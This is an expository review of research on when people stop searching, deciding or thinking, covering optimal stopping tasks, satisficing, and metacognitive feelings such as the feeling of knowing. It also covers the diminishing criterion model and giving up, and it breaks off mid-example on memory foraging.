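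In the best-known experiment, Seale and Rapoport (1997) found that people tend to stop too soon (*Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*). Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, describe the general finding as people using a strategy like the ideal one but with an earlier cut-off. *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* reports that people also stop too early when the reward rises with the quality of the person hired.

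Stopping early may not be much of a mistake. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* describes Todd and Miller's proposal that an early cut-off does nearly as well as the ideal one and needs fewer interviews. With ten applicants, rejecting the first two instead of the first three lowers Ben's chance of hiring the best one by 3.3 percentage points but saves him 1.3 interviews on average. If each interview costs him 3% of what the best applicant is worth, rejecting two is the better policy.

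The secretary problem also leaves out information that people usually have. An employer making their fiftieth hire has a good idea of what applicants are like. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) recreated this situation with an online game. Its 6,537 unpaid volunteers opened boxes of money one at a time, from a set of 7 or 15, and tried to stop at the largest sum. Players saw the actual sums, which came from the same distribution in every game, but nobody told them what that distribution was.

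Someone who knew the distribution could win 62% of the seven-box games. They would accept the first box only if it was in the top 12% of the distribution, and by the sixth box they would accept anything in the top half if it was also the largest so far. Players did badly in their first game but came within 5 to 10 percentage points of the ideal win rate after a few more. They also opened slightly fewer boxes as they improved, so some of their early mistakes came from stopping too late. Seale and Rapoport, who showed people only ranks, had found no such improvement.

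### A bar that moves in a straight line

Baumann and colleagues studied a task closer to ordinary shopping. In their first experiment, 129 people each bought 200 plane tickets. For each purchase they saw up to ten prices, one at a time, and could not go back to one they had rejected. If they reached the tenth, they had to take it. Prices averaged $180 with a standard deviation of $20, and participants practised with the distribution beforehand. Cheaper tickets earned more points.

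Simon's backward calculation gives the best policy. The tenth ticket costs $180 on average, so the buyer should accept the ninth if it costs less than that. Repeating this reasoning for earlier tickets gives a highest acceptable price of about $172 for the eighth, $162 for the fifth and $156 for the first. This limit rises slowly over the early tickets and steeply at the end.

In the model that Baumann and colleagues proposed, the acceptable price climbs in a straight line instead. The model has three parameters: the acceptable price at the start, the amount by which it rises, and β, which describes how consistently the person applies it. If x is the ticket's price and t the acceptable price at that point, then:

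chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(β(x − t)))

At the typical β estimate of about 0.21, people accept a ticket $10 below their acceptable price 89% of the time and one $10 above it 11% of the time.

The straight line fitted almost as well as a model with ten parameters that let the acceptable price take any value at each position. The ideal curve with an adjustable bias failed a check of fit for 35% of participants, compared with 8% for the ten-parameter model. A version of the secretary rule, in which a person rejects the first few tickets and then takes the next one cheaper than all of them, failed the check for everyone. Every participant's acceptable price rose during the search, so they all lowered their standards.

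A threshold for accepting tickets that changes in a straight line is too lenient early on and too strict later. Participants stopped at ticket 4.7 on average, while an ideal buyer would have stopped at 5.2. But they accepted the ninth ticket only 28% of the time, when they should have accepted it half the time. Overall, they earned only 6% less than an ideal buyer would have.

A second experiment, with 272 people, varied how common cheap tickets were. People searched too long when bargains were rare and stopped too early when they were plentiful, as the best straight-line rule predicts. In a third experiment, 95 people shopped for 60 products at prices based on Amazon's, without being trained on the price distribution, and the straight-line rule again fitted well.

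People in the first and third experiments did not improve with practice, unlike the players in Goldstein's box game. The tasks differ in several ways, but one plausible reason is that the box players were learning what sums to expect, which the ticket buyers already knew. If so, people learn about the options from experience more readily than they learn the best rule.

A good fit also doesn't prove that people have a price in mind. *Cognitive models of sequential choice in the optimal stopping task* challenges the assumption that they use thresholds at all.

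### When to stop inventing

In all these tasks, the options already exist. Zhao, Vélez and Griffiths, in *A Rational Model of Innovation by Recombination* (2024), studied people who had to create their own. Players had ten actions in each round of a game. They could use each action either to collect an item's points or to try to combine two items into a more valuable one. Trying to combine items earned no immediate points and could fail.

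Let p be the chance that a fusion succeeds, w the factor by which it multiplies an item's value, and r the value of the best item so far. With s actions left, collecting until the end earns s × r. Trying one fusion first earns (s − 1) × r × (1 + p(w − 1)) on average. Fusing is therefore worthwhile as long as:

s ≥ 1 / (p(w − 1)) + 1

If fusions succeed 80% of the time and multiply the value by 1.5, the right-hand side is 3.5. The player should therefore keep fusing while at least four actions remain, which means fusing seven times and then collecting three times.

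The researchers assigned 210 people to four versions of the game and told them the chance of success and the multiplier. In 64% to 74% of rounds, depending on the version, people fused for a while and then switched once to collecting, as the ideal player does. Their timing was less accurate:

| Chance of success | Multiplier | Ideal number of fusions | Most common number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 9 | 9 |
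| 80% | 1.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 20% | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0 | 0, with 5 almost as common |

The two middle versions have the same ideal stopping point, but people fused less in the one where successes were rarer and worth more. In the last version, fusing is never worthwhile on average, but many people still tried it several times.

Zhang and Zhao, in *The Art of Knowing When to Stop* (2024), fitted two simpler models to the same data. Both start from the switch points people chose in practice rounds and adjust them after each round, according to what switching earlier or later would probably have earned. The first model assumes that later rewards will match those at the switch. The second assumes that a fixed number of fusions will succeed, such as eight out of ten. The first fitted better than the ideal rule in all four versions, and the second in three. However, the ideal rule predicts the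 same switch point for everyone, so a model that allows people to differ can easily fit better. The results therefore support the claim that people vary and adjust more strongly than the claim that they use either procedure.

### Is satisficing just optimising with the costs counted?

An economist might reply that Simon's seller is an optimiser after all. Waiting for another buyer takes time and effort, so accepting a decent offer may be the best choice. The aspiration level would then be another name for the optimal acceptance price.

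Simon agreed that there would be an optimal amount of searching if people could measure the cost of finding more options. But he argued that they generally don't know this cost, and that satisficing is useful because it doesn't require them to. The disagreement was also about what counts as economics. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Milton Friedman and other leading economists had placed the study of how people actually decide outside their field.

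Counting the time and effort of deciding also leads back to the regress problem. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) responds by judging an action separately from the deliberation behind it. On a view like this, Ben can be right to stop looking at flats even if the flat he takes is the wrong choice.

The ideal seller also uses a threshold, so people's use of thresholds doesn't show whether they settle for good enough. How the threshold changes from one position to the next is more informative. If looking at another plane ticket takes time or effort, a buyer should accept higher prices at every position. This could explain why Baumann's participants bought too readily at the start. But it makes their later behaviour harder to explain, because they should then have accepted the ninth ticket more than half the time, and they accepted it 28% of the time.

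A more promising defence is that the straight line is the best rule for a mind that can't easily do the backward calculation. It needs only a starting price and a rate of increase, and it costs people 6% of their earnings. This explanation is resource-rational in Lieder and Griffiths's sense and compatible with satisficing, since a person following the rule still just checks each option against a standard.

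However, the difficulty of finding the ideal rule does not seem to be the whole explanation. Zhang and Zhao cite a 2024 experiment by Singmann and others in which people were given the rule and did no better.

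## What tells people that they know the answer?

People judge whether they know an answer from indirect cues, such as how familiar the question looks or how quickly an answer comes to mind. They experience this judgment as a feeling and use it to decide whether to keep thinking. On many tasks these feelings predict accuracy better than chance. The feelings are unreliable when the cue has little to do with being right, as in the bat-and-ball problem, where the wrong answer comes to mind quickly.

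### Six feelings and what they control

In their 2017 framework, Ackerman and Thompson divide people's monitoring of their own reasoning into several judgements and link each one to a decision. Older research adds two more, the feeling of knowing and warmth, which makes six in roughly this order:

| Feeling | Decision it may control | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of solvability: can I solve this? | Start, skip the problem or get help | It predicts how long people work on a puzzle |
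| Feeling of knowing: is the answer in my memory? | Search memory or work it out; keep searching or give up | It predicts both choices |
| Feeling of rightness: is my first answer correct? | Keep the first answer or rethink it | It predicts rethinking on many tasks |
| Warmth: am I getting close? | Carry on, answer or change approach | Early confidence ratings predict time spent |
| Feeling of error: did I make a mistake? | Rethink the answer | Unclear, because people usually had no chance to change it |
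| Final confidence: how likely is my answer to be correct? | Give the answer, act on it or say "I don't know" | It predicts whether people act |

Most of this evidence is correlational. Ackerman and Thompson also point out that researchers know little about what makes people give up, partly because many experiments don't let participants do so.

### Is the problem worth starting?

People form a quick impression of whether they can solve a problem before they start on it, and this impression can be backwards. For example, HIWEN and HNWEI are both anagrams of "whine". People judge pronounceable anagrams like HIWEN to be easier, but these are harder to solve. Someone who skipped the anagrams that looked difficult would therefore skip the easier ones.

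When Ackerman and Thompson published their framework, hardly anyone had tested whether this first impression affects what people do next. *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* (Ackerman, 2019) describes a later experiment with Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes that follow a hidden rule. The researchers also included some grids with no rule. People glanced at each grid and judged whether it had a solution, and their judgement predicted how long they later worked on it, even after the researchers accounted for other cues. In another study, people were more likely to think a problem was solvable if it brought more associations to mind.

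### The feeling of knowing

Suppose Ben can't remember the name of the tiny country between France and Spain, but is sure he would recognise it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether such feelings are accurate. People tried to recall the answers to questions, judged whether they would recognise the ones they had missed, and then took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the feeling predicted fairly accurately which answers they would recognise. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, reports that in the many later studies such feelings were more accurate than chance but far from perfect.

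Hart thought the feeling of knowing was useful because it could stop people from searching for something that isn't in their memory. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found some support for this idea. When people gave up without an answer, they had searched longer if the feeling was stronger. When they gave a wrong answer, this relationship disappeared or reversed, perhaps because having something to say was enough to end the search.

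Hart proposed that an internal monitor directly detects whether the answer is in memory. Koriat compares this to a computer's file directory, which shows that a file exists without anyone having to open it. Later experiments suggest that people instead use clues to infer whether they know the answer.

### Familiar questions feel answerable

Some of the best evidence comes from arithmetic. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people two-digit addition and multiplication problems, repeating many of them so that people gradually learned the answers. Each time, people had 850 milliseconds to choose whether to recall the answer or calculate it. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose recall, which was too little time to calculate, or 20 seconds if they chose calculation. They earned far more for correct recall than for correct calculation.

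People generally chose well, and could usually recall the answer when they had said they could. But Reder and Ritter also included problems with the operator switched, so someone who had practised 38 × 57 might see 38 + 57. People were just as likely to think they knew the answer to a switched problem, which they had never learned, as the answer to the original.

One objection is that people may have misread the new problem as the old one and glimpsed the old answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues tested this with 25 students in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997). They showed some problems repeatedly but, on five of seven occasions, cleared the screen as soon as the student had chosen between recall and calculation. These problems became familiar, but students got little practice with the answers. If a glimpse of the answer produced the feeling, students should have chosen to calculate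 these problems. But their choices depended on how familiar the problem was, not on whether they could retrieve an answer.

The same separation appears with words. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people learn word pairs and later try to recall the second word from the first. Rating the first word for pleasantness beforehand increased people's feeling of knowing without improving their recall. Recall did improve when people had produced the second word themselves instead of reading it, but their feeling of knowing did not increase.

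### Anything that comes to mind counts

Besides familiarity, people also notice what comes to mind when they search their memory. In Koriat's accessibility account, the feeling of knowing depends on how much information comes to mind and how easily, whether or not the information is correct.

He tested this with 30 students and 40 meaningless strings of four letters, such as FKDR. Each string appeared for one second. The students then named ink colours for about 18 seconds, which was meant to keep them from rehearsing the letters. Next, they reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong, so they had a reason not to guess. Finally, they rated their chance of recognising the string among eight options, then tried to pick it out.

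The average rating rose from 18% when students reported no letters to 88% when they reported four. Their success at picking out the string also rose, from 12%, which is about chance, to 90%. But wrong letters raised the ratings too. In 19 of Koriat's 20 comparisons between cases with the same number of correct letters, the cases with more wrong letters had higher ratings, even though students with more wrong letters were generally worse at recognising the string. On two occasions, a student reported four wrong letters because they had remembered the previous string, and the ratings on those occasions averaged 90%.

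The feeling still predicts accuracy because most of what comes to mind is correct. In this experiment, 89% of the reported letters were correct. Suppose Ben takes a 20-question quiz and feels that he knows the answer whenever something comes to mind, which happens 12 times. If 11 of those answers are correct, his feeling is a good guide. Now suppose the quiz is full of questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", to which many people wrongly answer Sydney. Ben might again think of 12 answers and feel just as knowledgeable, but get only three right.

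Koriat had found a similar pattern in 1976, when he asked people to match pairs of English opposites with their translations in unrelated languages. A stronger feeling of knowing went with greater accuracy on the pairs that people mostly matched correctly, but with lower accuracy on the pairs they mostly got wrong. His follow-up to the letter experiment, *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, extended the account to general knowledge. People felt more sure of knowing an answer if the question tended to bring answers to mind, whether or not they could recognise the correct one.

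Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that the familiarity of the question has its effect early, while what comes to mind matters later, and only if the question was familiar enough to prompt a search. If so, people can drop an unfamiliar question almost at once, or search for a while and give up if little comes to mind.

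### The feeling of rightness

Once people think of an answer, they have to decide whether to keep it. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook studied this decision in 2011 with a two-response method, which Ackerman and Thompson describe. People give the first answer they think of, often under a deadline, and rate how right it feels. They can then think for as long as they like before giving a final answer. The researchers measure how long people rethink and whether they change their answer.

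Some of the problems were syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example:

- Some of the artists are beekeepers.
- All of the chemists are artists.

If all of the chemists are artists and some of the artists are beekeepers, it doesn't follow that some of the chemists are beekeepers, because the artists who keep bees may all be people who aren't chemists. The conclusion is tempting, though, and it fits a simple shortcut, which is to copy the less informative of the two quantifiers, in this case "some". People responded faster to conclusions that fitted the shortcut and felt more strongly that their answers were right. They also spent less time rethinking those answers and changed fewer of them. All of this was true whether or not the conclusions were valid.

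Since then, researchers have found the same link between weak feelings of rightness and longer rethinking in many simple and complex tasks. But they measured the feeling without manipulating it, so a problem's difficulty might make people both less sure and slower, without the doubt causing the extra thinking. The causal evidence is better for memory, where experiments by Metcalfe and Finn linked people's judgements of how well they had learned something to what they chose to study again.

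When people have only a weak feeling that their answer is right, they tend to think more, but this improves the answer less reliably. People often keep their first answer after rethinking it, and many of those who end up with the correct answer had it from the start.

### Getting warmer

Longer problems give people time to sense whether they are making progress. Simon and his colleagues thought this sense could guide the search for a solution, since a person can compare their current position with their goal and prefer moves that bring them closer.

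In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) tested whether people feel themselves getting closer to a solution. Students worked on algebra problems, such as factoring x² + 6x + 9, and on insight problems, which seem to need one sudden idea. In one insight problem, they had to explain how a prisoner whose rope was half as long as he needed could escape by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The answer is that he split it lengthwise. Every 15 seconds, the students rated how close they felt to a solution by marking a line from "cold" to "hot". In the last minute before a correct solution, their ratings rose gradually for algebra but hardly at all for insight problems.

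Before starting, the students had also ranked five problems of each type by how likely they were to solve them, and estimated their chance of solving each one. Metcalfe and Wiebe compared these rankings with the results using a statistic called gamma. It is easier to understand as a percentage, which is how often a student had ranked a problem they solved above one they missed. Guessing would give 50%.

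| | Algebra | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance students gave themselves | 73% | 59% |
| Problems they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the student's own feeling | 70% | 54% |
| Pairs ranked correctly by how many students solved each problem | 80% | 89% |

The students had some idea of which algebra problems they would solve, but almost no idea of which insight problems they would solve. For both kinds of problem, the whole group's success rate predicted a student's success better than the student's own feeling did. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) had found that group success rates had a similar advantage for general-knowledge questions.

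Stopping when you no longer feel you are getting warmer would therefore work better for algebra than for insight problems, where people can feel cold until just before they succeed. Rising warmth can even be a bad sign. In an earlier study by Metcalfe, which used insight problems and anagrams, warmth rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before 78% of correct solutions, but climbed more steadily before wrong ones. Feeling cold is not a reason to continue either, because someone who will never solve the problem may feel just as cold.

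Metcalfe and Wiebe admit they had no clear definition of an insight problem. They suggest defining one by a sudden jump in warmth, but then it would be true by definition that warmth doesn't build up before an insight.

### Sensing a mistake and being sure

After answering, people sometimes feel that something went wrong. Researchers have studied this feeling of error with the bat-and-ball problem and with a task in which people judge whether the middle number of three, such as 12, 21 and 30, is halfway between the others. People had stronger feelings of error after wrong answers than after correct ones. Ackerman and Thompson note that these experiments gave people no chance to correct themselves, so it is unclear whether the feeling would have made them reconsider. The feeling of error may also be just a very weak feeling of rightness.

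There is some indirect evidence that this kind of doubt affects what people do. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* (Białek, 2023) describes work by Wim De Neys on problems with a tempting wrong answer. People were slower and less confident when they gave that answer than when they solved similar problems where the tempting answer was correct. In another experiment, people who felt more conflict about their first answers were more likely to change them given the chance, both in the same session and when they repeated the task two weeks later. However, the doubt can be faint, as it seems to have been among Mata's students.

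Final confidence has a clearer connection to behaviour. Ackerman and Thompson describe studies in which people decided whether to submit an answer for marking or give a treatment for a made-up disease. Confident people acted on their decisions, whether or not those decisions were correct. So overconfident people acted when they shouldn't have, and underconfident people held back when they were right. In Nelson and Narens's terms, both groups' control worked, but their monitoring was inaccurate.

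Confidence can also rise for poor reasons. People often keep gathering useless information, even when they have to pay for it. Ackerman and Thompson suggest that people do this to reach a certain level of confidence, and that even useless information makes them surer.

### Why an easy answer feels right

The most studied cue is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes. People tend to be more confident in answers they reach quickly. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues found that the speed of a first answer predicted how right it felt in two kinds of reasoning problem. How easy a problem is to read seems to matter less. Hard-to-read type doesn't make reasoning problems seem more difficult or change how well people solve them.

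But a link between speed and confidence doesn't prove that speed causes confidence. If Ackerman's diminishing criterion model is right, people could be less confident in slow answers because they have lowered their standards by the time they give them, not because the answers were hard to reach.

Topolinski and Reber got around this problem in 2010 by controlling how quickly a solution appeared. They showed people a problem followed by a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The problems included anagrams, equations and word puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "rocking", "wheel" and "high" (the answer is "chair"). The solution appeared 50, 150 or 300 milliseconds after the problem. People accepted it more often after the 50-millisecond delay, whether or not it was correct. Since the experimenters chose the delay, it didn't indicate whether the solution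 was correct, and participants couldn't lower their standards as they worked longer.

This shows that fluency can make an answer seem correct, but not that it makes people stop thinking, because the participants only had to accept or reject a solution. The evidence that fluency makes people stop is still the correlation between the feeling of rightness and rethinking.

Familiar content can mislead people in the same way. They are more confident when they reason about familiar things, even though background knowledge can bias them and make their reasoning worse.

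### How far should people trust these feelings?

People are often right to trust these feelings. Ackerman notes that fluency is a valid cue overall, because the answers to easy problems tend to come quickly and be correct. Reder and Ritter's participants made good choices in under a second. When Koriat grouped the trials in his letter experiment by rating, the ratings correlated with actual recognition at 0.97. Psychologists have a reason to study problems on which the feelings fail, because these reveal which cues people use. Their experiments may therefore make the feelings look less reliable than they are in everyday life.

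However, these feelings are least helpful where people most need them. Ackerman and Thompson report that confidence and accuracy can be uncorrelated on difficult reasoning tasks, and are only modestly correlated on simple ones. People who do badly on a test are less confident than those who do well, but they also overestimate themselves more.

People can also miss things that plainly affect their chances of being right. Ackerman and Zalmanov gave some people problems with four possible answers to choose from, and had others type in their own answers. The multiple-choice group got more right, but their confidence did not reflect this advantage. In both groups, confidence varied with how long each answer had taken.

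People can therefore reasonably trust a feeling of knowing on the kinds of questions where their easy answers have usually been correct. When a problem is unfamiliar or may be a trick question, the same feeling is weak evidence that the answer is right. Likewise, a language model's confidence signals are useful only on tasks where they correlate with correct answers.

Training may help, though the results so far are limited. When researchers taught university students to solve especially difficult syllogisms, the students became less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so they still did not know which ones needed more thought.

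## When do people accept a doubtful answer, switch or give up?

People tend to accept a doubtful answer after spending a long time on a problem. They tend to give up when their confidence is low, and to switch to something else when they stop making progress.

### Why are slow answers less confident?

Suppose Ben is doing a crossword and fills in each answer once he is 80% sure of it. Some clues take him ten seconds and others take three minutes. The slow ones take longer only because his confidence rises more slowly, so he should be about equally sure of both sets of answers when he fills them in.

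In the discrepancy reduction model, which goes back to Nelson and Narens's 1990 framework, a person sets a target, compares it with how well they think they are doing, and keeps working until they close the gap. Dunlosky and Thiede propose in *What makes people study more?* that people raise or lower the target to suit their goals, and study longer when it is higher. But if the target stays fixed while someone works on a problem, the time they take should not predict their final confidence.

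In most tasks, people are less confident in answers that take them longer. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, gave 193 people verbal analogies such as "Chick is to hen as calf is to what?" The longer a person took over an answer, the less sure of it they usually were, with average correlations between −0.29 and −0.40 across groups. The model also doesn't fit very hard problems well, because it implies that Ben will work forever on a clue if he can never become 80% sure of his answer.

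### A standard that falls with time

In Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, people still have a target level of confidence, but it drops the longer they think. Their confidence rises in the meantime, and they answer when it meets the target.

Suppose Ben at first requires 80% confidence before he answers, and lowers this by 10 points every 30 seconds, while his confidence rises by 10 points every 30 seconds. If he starts an easy clue at 60%, he answers after 30 seconds with 70% confidence. If he starts a hard one at 20%, he answers after 90 seconds with 50% confidence. His confidence rose on both clues, but he is less sure of the slower answer. The model also includes a time limit, after which he offers the best answer he has.

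*A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013) tested the model on 44 students. They solved word puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). Three seconds into each puzzle, and every 15 seconds after that, they rated their confidence in whatever solution they were considering. They could answer at any time and then gave a final rating. Half of them also had a "don't know" button.

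Ackerman sorted each student's answers into quarters, from fastest to slowest. Final confidence was lower in the slower quarters, but within the quarters, confidence rose from the first rating to the last. In the group with the button, students' confidence averaged 33% when they began problems in the second-fastest quarter, and they kept working. In the slowest quarter, they submitted answers at the same average confidence. Both results are hard to explain with a fixed criterion. If it was above 33%, students should have withheld the answers in the slowest quarter, and if it was 33% or lower, they could have stopped within seconds on many problems in the second-fastest quarter. However, this compares averages for different problems, and only 26 of the 44 students gave enough early ratings for the analysis of rising confidence.

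Students who had a "don't know" button took an average of 29.0 seconds per answer, compared with 41.6 for those without it. They took 56.9 seconds on average to press the button, so it seems to have lowered the average mainly by removing slow answers. More surprisingly, these students still submitted some slow answers in which they had little confidence, apparently because they thought them good enough.

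In the second experiment, 40 students worked on 12 problems with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Confidence was higher than for the word puzzles, but it still fell from the fastest third of answers to the slowest. This happened even though more thinking could have made students surer, by helping them find the trick or talk themselves into the wrong answer. Only six of the 20 students who had a "don't know" button used it.

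Ackerman reported five experiments in *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014). The longer people spent on a problem, the less confidence they required in an answer, and this drop was larger when they had less to gain from a right answer or were under time pressure. If people also stop at a time limit, their thinking time should level off on the problems they are least sure about, so the relation between time and confidence should be a curve. Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov later tested this prediction in problem solving and real web searches in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*.

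Lowering the standard can be sensible. An ideal thinker's bound also falls when problems vary in difficulty, because slow progress suggests a hard problem. Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues (2018), in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, give a similar reason for choices between two gambles. The longer someone has weighed the gambles without a clear winner, the more likely it is that they are nearly equal, so the less there is to lose by picking the wrong one. In their model, a person consults their own preferences repeatedly, and the confidence they require after k samples is:

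required confidence = max{ 0.5, 1 − d(k − 1) }

Here d describes how quickly the person compromises. If d is 0.05, they require 95% after two samples, 80% after five and 50% after eleven, when they will take whichever gamble is ahead. The falling standard is an assumption of this model, so the model isn't evidence that people have one.

### Does slowness itself lower confidence?

On a rival account, people treat slowness as a sign of a poor answer. If Ben takes three minutes over a clue, he may trust his answer less than if he had found it in ten seconds, even though his standard never changed. Topolinski and Reber's experiment on the timing of solutions suggests that people can trust an answer more when it comes quickly.

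Ackerman's main reply is that the students' confidence rose as they worked. If they had judged only by the time they had spent, it should have dropped every 15 seconds. But a student who thinks of a better word has a new reason to be confident, and this could outweigh a penalty for slowness. The rising ratings therefore show that slowness isn't the only influence on confidence, but they don't show how large its influence is.

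The effects of incentives and time pressure are harder to explain with the rival account. Having less to gain from being right doesn't make slowness a stronger sign of error, but it does give people more reason to settle for a doubtful answer. Ackerman also notes that if people judged by time alone, the correlation between time and confidence would be much stronger than the typical −0.4. This argument is weak on its own, since ratings are noisy and people use other cues too.

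Ackerman accepts the rival account for simple tasks, such as memorising pairs of familiar words.

Some tasks don't show the decline. Ackerman reanalysed an experiment in which 212 people answered general-knowledge questions with a range of numbers, such as a ten-year period for the start of the French Revolution. The participants were about as confident in their slow answers as in their fast ones, as the discrepancy reduction model predicts. Researchers have tried to work out why tasks differ in this way, with inconsistent results.

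### Saying "I don't know"

In the diminishing criterion model, people give up only when they run out of time. But people sometimes say "I don't know" almost at once. In 1981 Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people first search their memory quickly. If they find nothing relevant, they immediately say they don't know. Otherwise they examine what they found, and may still say they don't know, but much later.

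Ackerman's 2026 paper therefore adds a third stopping rule, a level of confidence below which people give up. Across three experiments with 596 people, participants answered each question, rated their confidence, and then chose whether to submit the answer. In the analogy tasks, most groups gained two points or pence for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and got nothing for "don't know". With these payoffs, submitting an answer produces a gain on average only if its chance of being right is above 50%. Depending on the group, 30% to 48% of withheld answers were right, compared with 70% to 77% of submitted answers, so withholding them was the better choice on average.

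Participants gave up at about the same confidence whether they had been thinking for a short or long time. This level held steady when the button read "skip" instead of "I don't know", and when participants earned a bonus for speed. However, many participants gave up on only a few questions, and the combined analysis rules out only average correlations between thinking time and confidence stronger than about 0.3.

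People also gave up less often than they should have. One group of 63 started with a bonus of 60 pence, lost four pence for each wrong answer and gained nothing for right ones. Their best policy was to press "don't know" every time, as fast as possible, but only one person did. The group gave up on 23% of questions, compared with 12% under the ordinary payoffs. Ackerman suggests that they may have cared about their reputation on the recruitment website, or may simply have been curious.

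Everyone in these experiments had to answer before giving up, so the results are better evidence about withholding an answer than about abandoning the search for one. Low confidence can't be the only signal for abandoning a search, since many searches begin with low confidence. The students in the 2013 experiment kept working on puzzles at 33% confidence, close to the level at which people gave up on analogies. They may have expected to make progress.

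### Who gives up?

Some people give up more readily than others. In *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering* (Law, Stankov and Kleitman, 2022), 176 students took three visual tests with an option to give up. They used it on only 4% to 14% of questions, depending on the test, but those who used it more on one test tended to use it more on another. The correlation was significant for two of the three pairs of tests (0.21 and 0.32).

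Students who gave up more also scored somewhat higher on cognitive ability (a correlation of 0.26) and had slightly better grades. Law and colleagues interpret giving up as strategic. They describe a rule in which a person multiplies the chance of solving a problem, P, by the gain from solving it, G, and subtracts the cost of trying, C. If G is 10 points and C is 2, a 30% chance gives 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so the problem is worth trying, while a 15% chance gives −0.5, so it is not. More able students may be better at judging when PG − C has reached zero. But confidence is close to an estimate of P, and students who were generally less confident did not give up more.

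Ackerman's combined data suggest the opposite about ability, since people who solved fewer problems gave up more often. The two findings could both be right. People who find a task harder have more questions on it worth giving up on, while Law and colleagues measured ability mostly with other tests.

People also differ in how long they allow themselves. In *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* (Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman, 2023), participants identified the missing piece in silhouettes made of geometric shapes. Chinese engineering students spent more than twice as long as a group from Europe and North America but solved only about 50% more, so they solved fewer per minute. Both groups, and a third group of Israeli students, showed the curve that the diminishing criterion model predicts. The Western group came from the general public and the students came from selective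 universities, so culture may not fully explain the difference.

### Stopping when progress slows

Nelson and Leonesio (1988) used the term "labour in vain" for their finding that people could spend a lot of extra study time for little or no gain. Under the discrepancy reduction model, this is hard to avoid because people work longest on the items furthest from the target.

Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) propose in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation* that people monitor how fast they are learning rather than how much they have learned. They continue while they feel they are making progress and stop when it falls close to zero. This can happen because they know the item, they have learned as much as they can for now and should return later, or the item is too hard.

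In a test of this, 19 people studied Spanish words for as long as they liked. On the last list, they also rated how well they knew each word when they stopped studying it. The ratings were spread across the whole scale, whereas they should have clustered around one level if people were aiming for a fixed level. People spent the most time on words they rated in the middle of the scale, and little time on words they felt they knew well or barely knew.

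Study time also correlated at 0.40 with how much the ratings had risen, which Metcalfe and Kornell take as support for their rule. The correlation is weaker evidence than the spread of ratings. People who study longer have more time to improve, so almost any stopping rule would produce some correlation. A better test would ask for ratings every few seconds and see whether people stop when the ratings level off.

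When people do move on, they tend to choose something easier. In another of Metcalfe and Kornell's experiments, people who had just got some words wrong chose half of them to study again. On average, they had rated their learning at 37% for the words they chose and 25% for the others, so they favoured words they felt closer to knowing.

Metcalfe and Kornell say they don't know whether any of this helps people learn. Some evidence suggests that people pace themselves reasonably well. In *The efficacy of self-paced study in multitrial learning*, De Jonge, Tabbers and colleagues gave everyone the same total time to study a list of paired Dutch and English words. People who set their own pace recalled more than people at most fixed speeds, although showing each pair 12 times, for two seconds each time, worked just as well.

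### Ending a search of memory

Sometimes there is no single answer. If Ben tries to list everyone from his old school class, he has to decide when no more names are coming. Researchers study this decision by letting people end the search themselves and measuring exit latency, the time between the last item they recall and their decision to stop. *Optional Stopping and the Termination of Memory Retrieval* reviews these experiments and reports that, as a rule, the more items people have recalled, the sooner they quit after the last one. Exit latency drops steeply at first and then levels off.

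This rules out a simple rule such as "stop after 20 seconds without a new name", which would make the last pause equally long however many names Ben had found. A rule that counts total failures works better. Suppose Ben stops at his thirteenth failed attempt to think of a name, and each attempt has the same chance of success. When he finds more names, more of the thirteen failures tend to come before the last name, so fewer come after it. On average, five failures follow the last name if he finds two names, three if he finds five, and two if he finds eleven.

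A fixed time limit would shorten the last pause (the exit latency) in much the same way, but it would make every search equally long, whereas a limit on failures allows longer searches when people find more. Harbison, Davelaar and Dougherty (2008), in *Stopping rules and memory search termination decisions*, compared four possible rules and found that only the one based on the total number of failures fitted what people did. But *A Rational Analysis of Memory Search Termination* also fits the exit latencies, using a formula derived from that analysis, so a good fit doesn't prove that people count their failures.

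### When to look elsewhere

People also switch categories while searching their memory. When asked to name animals, they might list several pets, then several farm animals, then some from Africa. Similarly, a bird that has eaten most of the berries on one bush has to decide when to fly to the next.

According to Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), a bird should ideally leave a bush when its rate of finding berries there falls to the average rate it can achieve overall, including the time it spends flying between bushes.

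Suppose Ben takes 4 seconds to think of a new category. The first animal in it then takes him 1 second, the second 2 more, the third 3, the fourth 5 and the fifth 8.

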